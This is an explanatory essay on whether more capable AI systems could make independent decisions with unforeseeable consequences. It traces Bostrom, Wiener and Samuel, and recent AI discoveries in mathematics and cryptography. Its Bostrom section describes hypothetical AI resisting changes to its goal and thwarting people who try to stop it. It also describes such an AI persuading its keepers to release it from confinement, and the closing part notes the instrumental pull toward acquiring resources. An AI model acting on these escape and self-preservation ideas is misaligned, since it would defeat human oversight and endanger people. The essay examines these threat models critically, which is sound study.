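# Could AI systems that know more than people make independent decisions with consequences no one can anticipate?

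## What did Bostrom warn of in 2003?

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asked what would follow if people built a superintelligence, by which he meant a mind far better than the best human minds at practically everything. The paper is one of the best-known modern statements of a fear that some pioneers of artificial intelligence (AI) have held for almost as long as the field has existed. They have feared that AI systems would come to know more than their makers and act on that knowledge unasked, in ways that nobody foresaw or could stop.

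### Models, training and agents

An AI model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text, an image or a board position as numbers and outputs other numbers, which a computer turns into words, pictures or moves. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly each part of the input affects the result. The large models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights or more.

Training is the process that sets the weights, and its basic idea is easiest to see in checkers. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a program playing the game against people by 1952. The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts that Samuel went on improving it by hand and then wondered whether the machine could make the improvements itself; his 1959 paper on the subject was the first to use the phrase "machine learning". The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of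 Automation*, described how such a program works. In the simplest kind, the programmer picks a few features of a position, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and gives each a fixed weight. The program scores every legal move as

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program does one thing more. From time to time it stops playing, goes back over the record of past games, works out which weights would have fitted best with the games won as against the games lost, and carries on with the new ones.

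Modern training uses the same idea on a much larger scale. A language model starts with random weights. It predicts the next word of a passage, and a procedure compares the prediction with the real word and shifts each weight slightly to make the prediction better. This repeats over a vast quantity of text. Developers then usually train the model further by scoring whole answers or finished tasks and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring results more likely.

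People write the training program, choose the data and decide what earns a high score, and the training procedure then produces the model's weights. No single line of code makes the model refuse a request, so a programmer can't look one up to find out why it did. Strick van Linschoten (2021), in *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’*, traces this way of working to an essay Samuel published in 1962, and notes how far it departs from ordinary programming, in which a person spells out each step.

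A model alone only turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to take a series of actions towards a goal, with tools such as a browser or a code editor and with little human intervention. Someone states a goal, and the model outputs a first action, such as a command to open a file. An ordinary program carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which outputs the next action. This loop repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. A person chose the goal but nobody chose the individual steps, so in a modest sense the agent makes decisions, whether or not it has a mind.

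### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the most capable people in nearly every field, and he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The definition doesn't depend on what the intellect runs on, which could be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue was good only at chess and, in Bostrom's judgement, was not vastly better than the best players even there. It also excludes the scientific community, which achieves things no single scientist could, because the community is not a single intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it.

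Other writers had suggested that superintelligence might arrive within a few decades. Bostrom thought it might take much longer, but he saw no good reason to dismiss the chance that some people then alive would live to see it. With stakes this large, he added, even a small probability would justify some serious thought.

Bostrom argued that superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions partly because of its effect on research. A machine better than people at science would speed up every other technology. It could also improve its own hardware and source code, so one superintelligence would lead to a more advanced one. Since it would be software, copying it would cost almost nothing once the hardware was there.

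Bostrom inferred from this that superintelligence might arrive suddenly. Getting from the computers of 2003 to roughly human-level AI looked much harder to him than getting from there to superintelligence, so the first step might take a long time and the second very little, perhaps "a matter of days rather than years". He presented this as a hypothesis and offered little evidence for it beyond his impression of how hard each step was. It still matters a good deal, because people usually learn to manage a technology by watching early versions go wrong, and a transition of a few days would leave no time for that. Whether the argument holds together is a separate question from how fast AI is improving.

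Bostrom addressed independent decisions most directly in two sentences of the paper. He allowed that a specialised system that thinks about a restricted set of problems might remain a tool, but wrote that a general superintelligence would be capable of "independent initiative" and of making its own plans, so people had better think of it as an autonomous agent. It seems right that a mind superior in every field would also be superior at planning, since planning is one of those fields. But a system that can make plans won't necessarily act on them unasked. Whether it does depends on its goals and on what people connect it to, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence specifies neither.

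On goals, his main point was that intelligence doesn't settle them. He gave two examples, of which the second became far more famous. One superintelligence might have as its "supergoal" the service of humanity, or of some particular person, with no wish at all to rebel; human beings are rarely willing slaves, but a machine need not share that trait. Another might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change it. A supergoal or "top goal" is what later writers call a final goal, something a system pursues for its own sake. Both examples are claims about what is possible, and neither is a forecast. They warn against reading human motives into machines, and that warning applies equally to someone who expects a machine to crave power and to someone who expects it to be kind because it is clever. (Bostrom also argued that a system with a clear top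 goal would tend to keep it, which matters for whether a mistake in the goal would ever correct itself.)

Bostrom also warned that a superior planner with technologies nobody else has would be very powerful and might have no rival. It could thwart attempts to stop it by killing other agents, persuading them to change their behaviour, or blocking their interference. He suggested that even a superintelligence on a disconnected computer, able to communicate only through a text screen, might talk its keepers into letting it out, and he mentioned some preliminary experimental evidence. That evidence was Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI box" role-play of 2002. A human played the machine, so the role-play shows that people can be talked into things but gives little evidence of what a machine would do.

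Bostrom described several ways a superintelligence project could go wrong. Its creators might build the system to serve only themselves. A well-meaning team might also make a big mistake in designing its goals. In the paperclip example, the machine would then turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. More subtly, the superintelligence could create what he called a false utopia, which people today would judge desirable but in which something essential to human flourishing had been permanently lost. This could happen without any hostile or absurd motive, because the machine would be delivering what its makers asked for, and they would not have known what they were leaving out.

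Bostrom's remedy was to give the first superintelligence "philanthropic values", with friendliness as its top goal. He also thought the machine could help with the wording by working out what people meant by a request or what they would want after long reflection. This answers the problem of the false utopia, but the help is useful only if the system already aims to give it honestly. Human designers therefore still have to do the first and hardest part of setting its goals.

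Summaries often leave out Bostrom's conclusion that the overall risk is lowest if people build superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible". He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will build it sooner or later, so humanity will face its risk anyway. A superintelligence that turned out well could then remove other dangers, and his example was advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists. Building superintelligence before nanotechnology might therefore spare people the second risk, whereas the reverse order would expose them to both.

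The reasoning is easy to put into figures, which Bostrom did not do. Let s be the chance that superintelligence ends in disaster and n the chance that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first and a good one removes the other danger, the total risk is s. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is

1 − (1 − n)(1 − s) = s + n − sn,

which is larger than s whenever n is above zero and s below one. So far Bostrom is right. The comparison assumes, though, that s is the same in both cases. Suppose that building superintelligence early carries a 20 per cent risk, that years of further safety work would halve this to 10 per cent, and that nanotechnology adds 5 per cent in the meantime. Waiting then gives a total of 14.5 per cent, and haste gives 20. The numbers are invented, but they show what his conclusion turns on: how much safer a delay would make the machine, compared with how much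 danger the delay lets in. The words "with great care" admit that s depends on how people go about it. They don't say what to do when care and speed conflict.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Others had warned about AI before Bostrom. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, traces these warnings from the fiction of Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920 to the computer scientists Alan Turing, Wiener and I. J. Good. Good warned in 1966 that a machine able to improve itself could escape control. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce doubted that machines could show initiative, writing in 1887 that every reasoning machine is "destitute of all originality, of all initiative". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* pairs this with Turing's 1950 suggestion that people could order a computer to be original by programming it to give answers they cannot predict.

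These two attitudes clashed in the journal *Science* in 1960. Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In an article based on a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore interfere with it at any time. He held that machines can and do exceed some of their designers' limits, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous.

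He offered checkers as proof, reporting that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, the learning machines clearly outplayed the person who had programmed them. They used tactics nobody had foreseen, and even the detailed weighting of their strategy showed originality. He also acknowledged the limits of machines. The checkers players were clumsy in the endgame, chess programs had reached only a fair amateur level, and he expected the brain to stay superior at some level of reasoning for a long time, though that level might keep rising.

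The article's more original point is about time. Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand every part of a machine's behaviour eventually. But if the machine works much faster than its operators can follow, their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", just as a driver who sees a wall may hit it before he can brake. He compared the operator's position with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles are sound but he can't stand up because he no longer senses where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator can have a working off switch and not know he should have used it until the damage is done.

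A machine's speed makes a badly stated purpose dangerous. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons, trained on war games because nobody can train it on real wars, which wins on points even though the nation does not survive. If people cannot interrupt a machine effectively, he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He had already made a similar point in a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, since published by Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on past technology scares. In it he predicted that machines would do what people ask, including what they ought never to have asked.

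Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves, which goes further than the factory example. He observed that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. A clever Greek slave must often have ended up directing his Roman master. Bostrom, by contrast, held that a machine can want only to serve, however intelligent it is.

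Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* on September 16, 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. He wrote that a machine does not work by magic, that "it does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from these by rules the programmer has also specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he said, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

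Some people in the field would have been comfortable with that last choice. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long report for *Fortune* magazine, described Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, as arguing that a man is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since his genes program him at birth and experience programs him after that. They thought the second option was true, and it left open whether a machine could have a will in whatever sense people do.

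By 1964 Samuel's checkers program beat him consistently. He attributed its wins to memory, accuracy and speed, since it used no information or technique unavailable to a human player. He told Burck that in about twenty years businessmen might discuss their problems with computers almost as they did with employees, and that machines would modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he believed people would stay on top, because a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how, which would take even greater human understanding.

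Samuel allowed one exception. Some researchers were building devices whose connections grew stronger by themselves after a successful response, as the brain's presumably do. The best known, the Perceptron of Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, learned to recognise letters and numbers. Samuel conceded that such techniques might in theory produce a machine that acted independently of people, but he put the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's AI models aren't copies of the brain, but like the Perceptron, they are networks whose connection strengths adjust automatically during training. This approach has prevailed over the designs Samuel found reassuring, in which a person understands the method first and then writes it down.

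This weakens Samuel's reply but doesn't refute it. People still choose the data and the score that a model trains on, so a defender of Samuel can say that any goal the model has derives from human choices. The reply's weak point is the word "subsidiary", because a goal that follows from what the programmers specified could still be harmful, and could be one that none of them had in mind or would have approved.

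The dispute about the will also misses Wiener's main argument. The bottle factory has no will, and nothing comes out of it that its owner did not put in, but it still ruins him. Samuel never changed his mind. His 1962 essay *Artificial Intelligence* describes AI in its abstract as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962). In comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears an almost paranoid obsession and largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the danger in machines lay in human stupidity given material form, not in any independent purpose of their own. That was a reasonable judgment on the record up to 1981, since computers had done a great deal of good and none had taken over anything. But people had programmed most of those computers step by step.

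Philosophers later made Samuel's point more precise. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines the best argument for the view that a machine's agency is only ever derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. Lynne Rudder Baker, who published the argument in 1981, held that acting requires intentions, and that forming an intention requires a first-person point of view, the capacity to think "I shall do this", which no amount of rule-governed processing can produce. Berkich replies that even people can act without meeting this standard. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs the nearest tree without first thinking a sentence about himself. If an intention needs only a favourable attitude towards a result, a belief that some action will bring it about, and the right causal link from these to the action, then it doesn't require self-consciousness,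 and a machine could in principle have intentions. This doesn't show that any existing system has them. People affected by a machine's actions may not need to settle whether it has intentions, since an action that no person chose is a practical problem either way.

### Five claims in one worry

When people say that an AI system might know better than they do and go its own way, they are usually making several claims at once. Five are worth keeping apart:

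1. The system knows more than people do, or can find out things that they can't.
2. It decides by itself: it takes steps that no person chose or approved one by one.
3. It serves interests of its own, meaning that it pursues a final goal which nobody meant to give it.
4. Nobody can foresee the consequences of what it does.
5. People cannot correct it in time. This is a failure of oversight, the ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and change or stop it before the harm is done.

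Bostrom's superintelligence with a faulty goal combines all five, which is why the scenario is so frightening. But any one of them can be true without the other four.

A system can know more than people without making independent decisions. A chess program that only recommends moves can calculate further ahead than any human player, but the player decides whether to follow its recommendations. The program has no goals of its own, the consequences end with the game, and anyone can close the program. A robot vacuum cleaner picks its own route around the room, but it knows far less than its owner, serves only the owner's purposes, and does nothing the owner couldn't predict or easily stop.

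Suppose the paperclip maker were only as intelligent as a junior office worker and could act only with a supervisor's approval. It would still have the alien goal of caring about nothing but paperclips, but everyone would know what it was going to propose, and the supervisor would refuse.

Unforeseen consequences do not require intelligence. A fault in a payroll program can produce a result that nobody imagined, and a clerk can correct it the same afternoon. When Wiener's car is a few metres from the wall, the driver can foresee exactly what will happen but can no longer prevent it, even though the car has no knowledge or goals and makes no decisions.

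Harm does not require all of the claims to be true either. In the bottle factory example, it requires only that the owner fails to foresee an outcome and does not find out about it right away. A superintelligence whose only goal is to serve could still produce the false utopia, so proving that machines have no interests of their own would not rule it out. Samuel's reply, if it is sound, refutes only the third claim. If a machine discovers something no human knew, that establishes only the first.

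The claims are logically separate but related in practice. Seeing further ahead than an opponent makes a player hard for that opponent to predict. People have fewer chances to notice a mistake when a system acts without asking, and less time at each chance when it works faster than they can read.

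## Do AI systems already find things no human knew?

Ada Lovelace made the classic objection to the claim that AI can know more than people do. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If she was right, a machine can work faster than its makers but can't discover anything they didn't put into it.

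Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that if the objection means a machine can never take anyone by surprise, it is false, because machines surprised him all the time. He conceded that this was largely his own fault, since he often hadn't calculated what to expect, or had done so carelessly. His better argument is that knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing all its consequences, though people tend to assume it does. Anyone who can multiply knows enough to define the prime numbers, for example, but still has to search for the large ones. So a machine that only worked out consequences could still tell people a great deal.

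Surprise is still weak evidence that a system has found something no human knew, because it depends on how hard the observer has thought. The checkers programs Wiener described surprised their programmers, who weren't champions. A result that experts had looked for and failed to find, but could confirm once they saw it, would be much stronger evidence.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play so early. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied, and he lost the game.

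AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. One of its networks estimated how likely a strong human player was to choose each move, and it gave this move about one chance in ten thousand. A second network, trained on games AlphaGo played against itself, estimated who was winning. AlphaGo combined the two in a search that looked many moves ahead, and chose the move. It can't have been imitating people, since what it had learned from human games counted against the move. Still, people had supplied the rules and the aim of winning, and nobody could prove that the move was the best available. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely.

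### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics gives a cleaner test than Go, because a proof is either right or wrong and the literature shows whether anyone had it before. Lovelace's view that machines cannot originate anything still held up fairly well on this test as late as October 2025. That month, an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of the problems, had missed.

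Seven months later an unreleased OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one, which gains roughly one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, where Erdős had expected practically no such gain. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* (2026). The proof used decades-old tools from algebraic number theory. Bloom explained that people had missed the answer because finding it required someone to spend serious time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, think of moving the construction into exotic number systems, and know a specialised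 theory well enough to do it. The model met all these conditions. This looks like an example of Turing's point about consequences, in which even experts had failed to see them.

The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't flatten any region, so people can work backwards from the output to the input near any point. According to the conjecture, they can then work backwards everywhere, because no two inputs give the same output.

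On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as a very casual social media post. He credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

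u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 at every point, so it meets the condition. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the last line comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0, and checking the rest takes only school-level arithmetic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

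The map was hard to find. The mathematician Terence Tao worked through the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The map consists of three polynomials with at most 120 coefficients each, but for the determinant to be constant, some 1,300 of its coefficients have to cancel. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find the map by brute force.

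He also set out an explanation that people had found afterwards. A cubic expression is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic therefore sends three different inputs to the same output. But as long as the two have no root in common, a small change can't turn one split into another, so different inputs close to a given one still give different outputs. One step in turning this idea into a map of ordinary three-dimensional space still looked like a miracle to Tao. He could verify it but had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. The conjecture remained open in two dimensions.

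On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, nearly all from one unreleased model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns a set of variables, each of which takes a value on a clock with p hours, and a list of rules that each fix the difference between two variables. The rules may clash. If a − b = 1 and b − c = 1, then a − c must be 2, so a third rule that a − c = 0 can't hold as well. When all the rules are compatible, you can easily find a solution by picking a value for one variable and following the rules to the others. Khot conjectured that when the rules are only almost compatible, so that some assignment satisfies 99 per cent of them, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even 1 per cent. This means it is at least as hard as a huge collection of problems for which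 researchers believe no efficient method exists.

Experts cared about the Unique Games Conjecture because it implies that, for a whole family of optimisation problems, the standard approximate methods are already about as good as any efficient method can be. They disagreed about whether it was true. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) quotes one researcher recalling that, before a series of papers got about halfway to a proof, some people expected a refutation.

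In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reported the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. At its centre was "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a short message as a very long string, so that someone who reads only a few places in the string can tell whether it is genuine. The model had not used the long code or the short code, the two that specialists would have thought of first. By the end of October Moshkovitz had studied the proof with Khot and others, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a talk abstract posted on Aaronson's blog, she called the innovation "Hadamard with a noise test", after a standard code. So the idea was new, but within about three weeks specialists could relate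 it to what they already knew.

Most of the October results are probably less original than this one. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to help grade the originality of the main devices in 38 of the most prominent families. Xie rated the Unique Games construction and a few others as new, and many as new combinations of established tools, but found no new foundational theory comparable to the great ones of the last century. The grades are provisional, but they fit what Bloom noticed in May.

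Almost nobody had understood the Unique Games proof when OpenAI released it. People trusted it because it was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People then only have to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. Many of the October papers came without this check, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of those, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* notes.

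In September, OpenAI's models also settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. In October, they proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. In November, Alpöge announced that he had produced, with Claude's help, a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers (IBTimes UK, *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?*, 2026).

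These results show that an AI system can discover something before people understand it. People then know that a statement is true but have little idea why. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. The five physicists who vetted the Yang–Mills result for OpenAI said they did not claim to fully understand its 1,147-page written argument, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

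### Physics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do the everyday calculations of theoretical physics. Specialists supplied 50 research problems with definite, unpublished answers that nobody could guess. One problem was to adapt a published calculation about a five-dimensional relative of a black hole to four dimensions. An author of the original paper needed about a day to do this. That was roughly the upper end for a typical problem, though physicists from neighbouring fields would have needed much longer.

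The agents worked without hints but could search the web and write programs. GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under 3 dollars per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, and the weakest of the five agents got 21. Without the web, Astra still got 46 right, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature.

At first Chandra and colleagues marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. These cases matter more for the present question than the score does, because the expert who had set the problem was mistaken. For most of the 50 problems, at least one person already had the answer, so the model was only matching what that person knew.

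The test has weaknesses. Each agent had only one run, and some of the specialists had used AI themselves when they worked out their solutions. A correct number also doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out about analytical arguments in general. The problems were also what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a new case. By October, agents working alone had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

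### Cryptography

A new theorem about optimisation problems makes little immediate difference to most people, but a discovery in cryptography could matter to them, because banking and private messages depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Anyone who learns that one of these problems is easier than expected also learns that the encryption relying on it is weaker than people thought.

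A mild case came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. No system in use depended on it. Researchers had been able to look for weaknesses in HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and the scheme was publicly withdrawn 17 hours after publication, according to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum.

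On November 30 Anthropic published four papers of results by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to stay secure against quantum computers. The Record (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems and one weakened it. In an *Initial Assessment* published the same month, a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), found that the result did not break the two US standards in question. The panel expected further improvements to the attack, however, and advised organisations to go on replacing their older systems. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the work and still had confidence in its standards.

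Other findings stayed unpublished. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography now in use. That week US officials urged a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reported in a second article. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody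 can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

None of this was a catastrophe, and most of the published November results were reassuring. But within a week two companies and several government bodies had to decide whom to tell, what to withhold and how fast to replace old systems.

### The distance from Bostrom's superintelligence

People chose the problems in nearly all these cases. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and published results for 372 families, a little under one in ten. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* records that when the company presented ten earlier results in August, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI didn't publish the exact prompts for the October results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds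 more results on major math problems*, so outsiders can't tell precisely how much direction the model had.

Human direction was sometimes decisive. In October two Microsoft researchers proved the KLS conjecture, a 1995 problem about the best way to cut a many-dimensional shape in two. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026) that AI agents explored more than 100 approaches and helped find a promising criterion. The researchers rejected the bad ideas and worked out themselves that they could apply the criterion repeatedly to sharpen its own result. Attempts with a similar computing budget but no human guidance failed. The Yang–Mills proof likewise built on a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban had worked out in the 1980s.

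The need for this kind of help seems to be shrinking quickly. According to Aaronson, the Navier–Stokes proof took some 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing. The October results took an average of about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro user, and most came from a single prompt.

The systems' strength also varies by field, and even within one. Aaronson pointed out that the October release contained no proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, and he was sure that one had been attempted. The physicist Edward Witten guessed that a solution to the second half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, was still pretty far off. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents asked to propose new physics problems fix on details that people find uninteresting, and don't readily switch to a better question when the first proves too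 hard. They say this is an impression that they can't quantify.

Mathematics is probably an unusually favourable field for AI, because its problems are stated exactly and a computer can often check the answers. This makes it easier to train a model and to trust its results. Bostrom's definition requires far more, including general wisdom and social skills, and no one has a tool that can check general wisdom the way Lean checks proofs. The systems of 2026 have outdone the best specialists on some of the hardest questions people have posed, but the evidence comes from a fairly narrow range of subjects.

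### Knowing more and deciding more

Lovelace's objection no longer holds for what machines can discover, but it holds up better for who starts the work. Mathew asked about the Jacobian conjecture, OpenAI's staff drew up the list of 4,000 problems, and people at the two companies decided whom to tell about the weaknesses in cryptography. The models did choose which lines of argument to follow and when to drop them, among other things, but a bad choice there wasted only computing time.

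The same kind of choice has other effects when the model is part of an agent that can send email, change files or spend money. A system gets that access from people, not by proving theorems, and people are more tempted to grant it as the system's answers improve.

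## Can people predict the decisions of a system more capable than they are?

People who give an agent access to their email or bank account would like to know beforehand what it will do there. Someone who reads an ordinary program's code patiently can often work this out. An argument that goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, suggests that nobody can do so for a system that is better at the task than they are. Vinge ran into the problem when he tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can't make up a plan that only someone cleverer would have thought of.

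*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, uses chess to argue that people can't predict exactly what a more capable system will do. If you knew where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it did. Since you can't play that well, you can't have known the moves. The same applies to Deep Blue's programmers, who had to give up predicting its exact moves to build something that played better than they did. The principle holds only when the game is too complicated for perfect play and the person is predicting without a machine's help.

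A study of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, gives some idea of how far a more capable system's choices can differ from those of human experts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program's internal numbers for patterns that appear in its games but not in human ones, and picked out chess positions that illustrate them. They showed these positions to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, close to the top of the game. The four players chose AlphaZero's move in 0, 25, 33 and 38 per cent of the positions, or about 13 out of 52 in total. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero's plan was to send the bishop further up the board first, provoke a pawn advance that left the black king more exposed, and then bring the bishop back to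 that square.

After the four players studied AlphaZero's calculations, they matched its choice in about 24 of 52 new positions. The sample is small, and the new positions may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also selected positions where the program departs from human habits, so the players would probably have agreed with it more often in ordinary ones. Still, some of the world's best chess players mostly failed to predict the program's moves in these positions.

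### Knowing the result but not the moves

Someone who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still be confident that it will win. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its next action and more sure of the final result.

A thought experiment shows how an observer can predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns in a chess game, the observer estimates the probability of each legal move. If there are 20, even an observer who knows nothing about strategy can give each a 5 per cent chance. That forecast is well calibrated, because over many such turns, moves given a 5 per cent chance will be played about one time in 20. Suppose Deep Blue is then replaced by RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the observer's percentages. The forecast for the next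 move is the same for both machines, but a sensible observer will bet on Deep Blue to win the game and on RandomBlue to lose it.

Suppose that one of the 20 moves wins, the other 19 lose, and the observer can't tell which is which. Deep Blue wins if its search finds the winning move, whereas RandomBlue has a one in 20 chance of picking it. If three such positions come up in a row, RandomBlue has a one in 8,000 chance of getting through all of them. The observer knows that Deep Blue picks the move with the best estimated chance of winning, but can't calculate which move that is, which is another example of Turing's point about consequences. The observer should therefore treat an odd move by RandomBlue as a probable blunder, but an odd move by Deep Blue as a sign that its search probably found something the observer missed.

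All of this depends on knowing that Deep Blue's goal is to win. If someone changed one line of the program so that it picked the move with the worst estimated chance of winning, the ignorant observer's forecast would still be 5 per cent for each move, but the machine would lose about as reliably as it used to win. An observer who doesn't know the goal can infer from the machine's skill only that it will probably achieve something, perhaps through steps that help with almost any goal, such as getting more resources.

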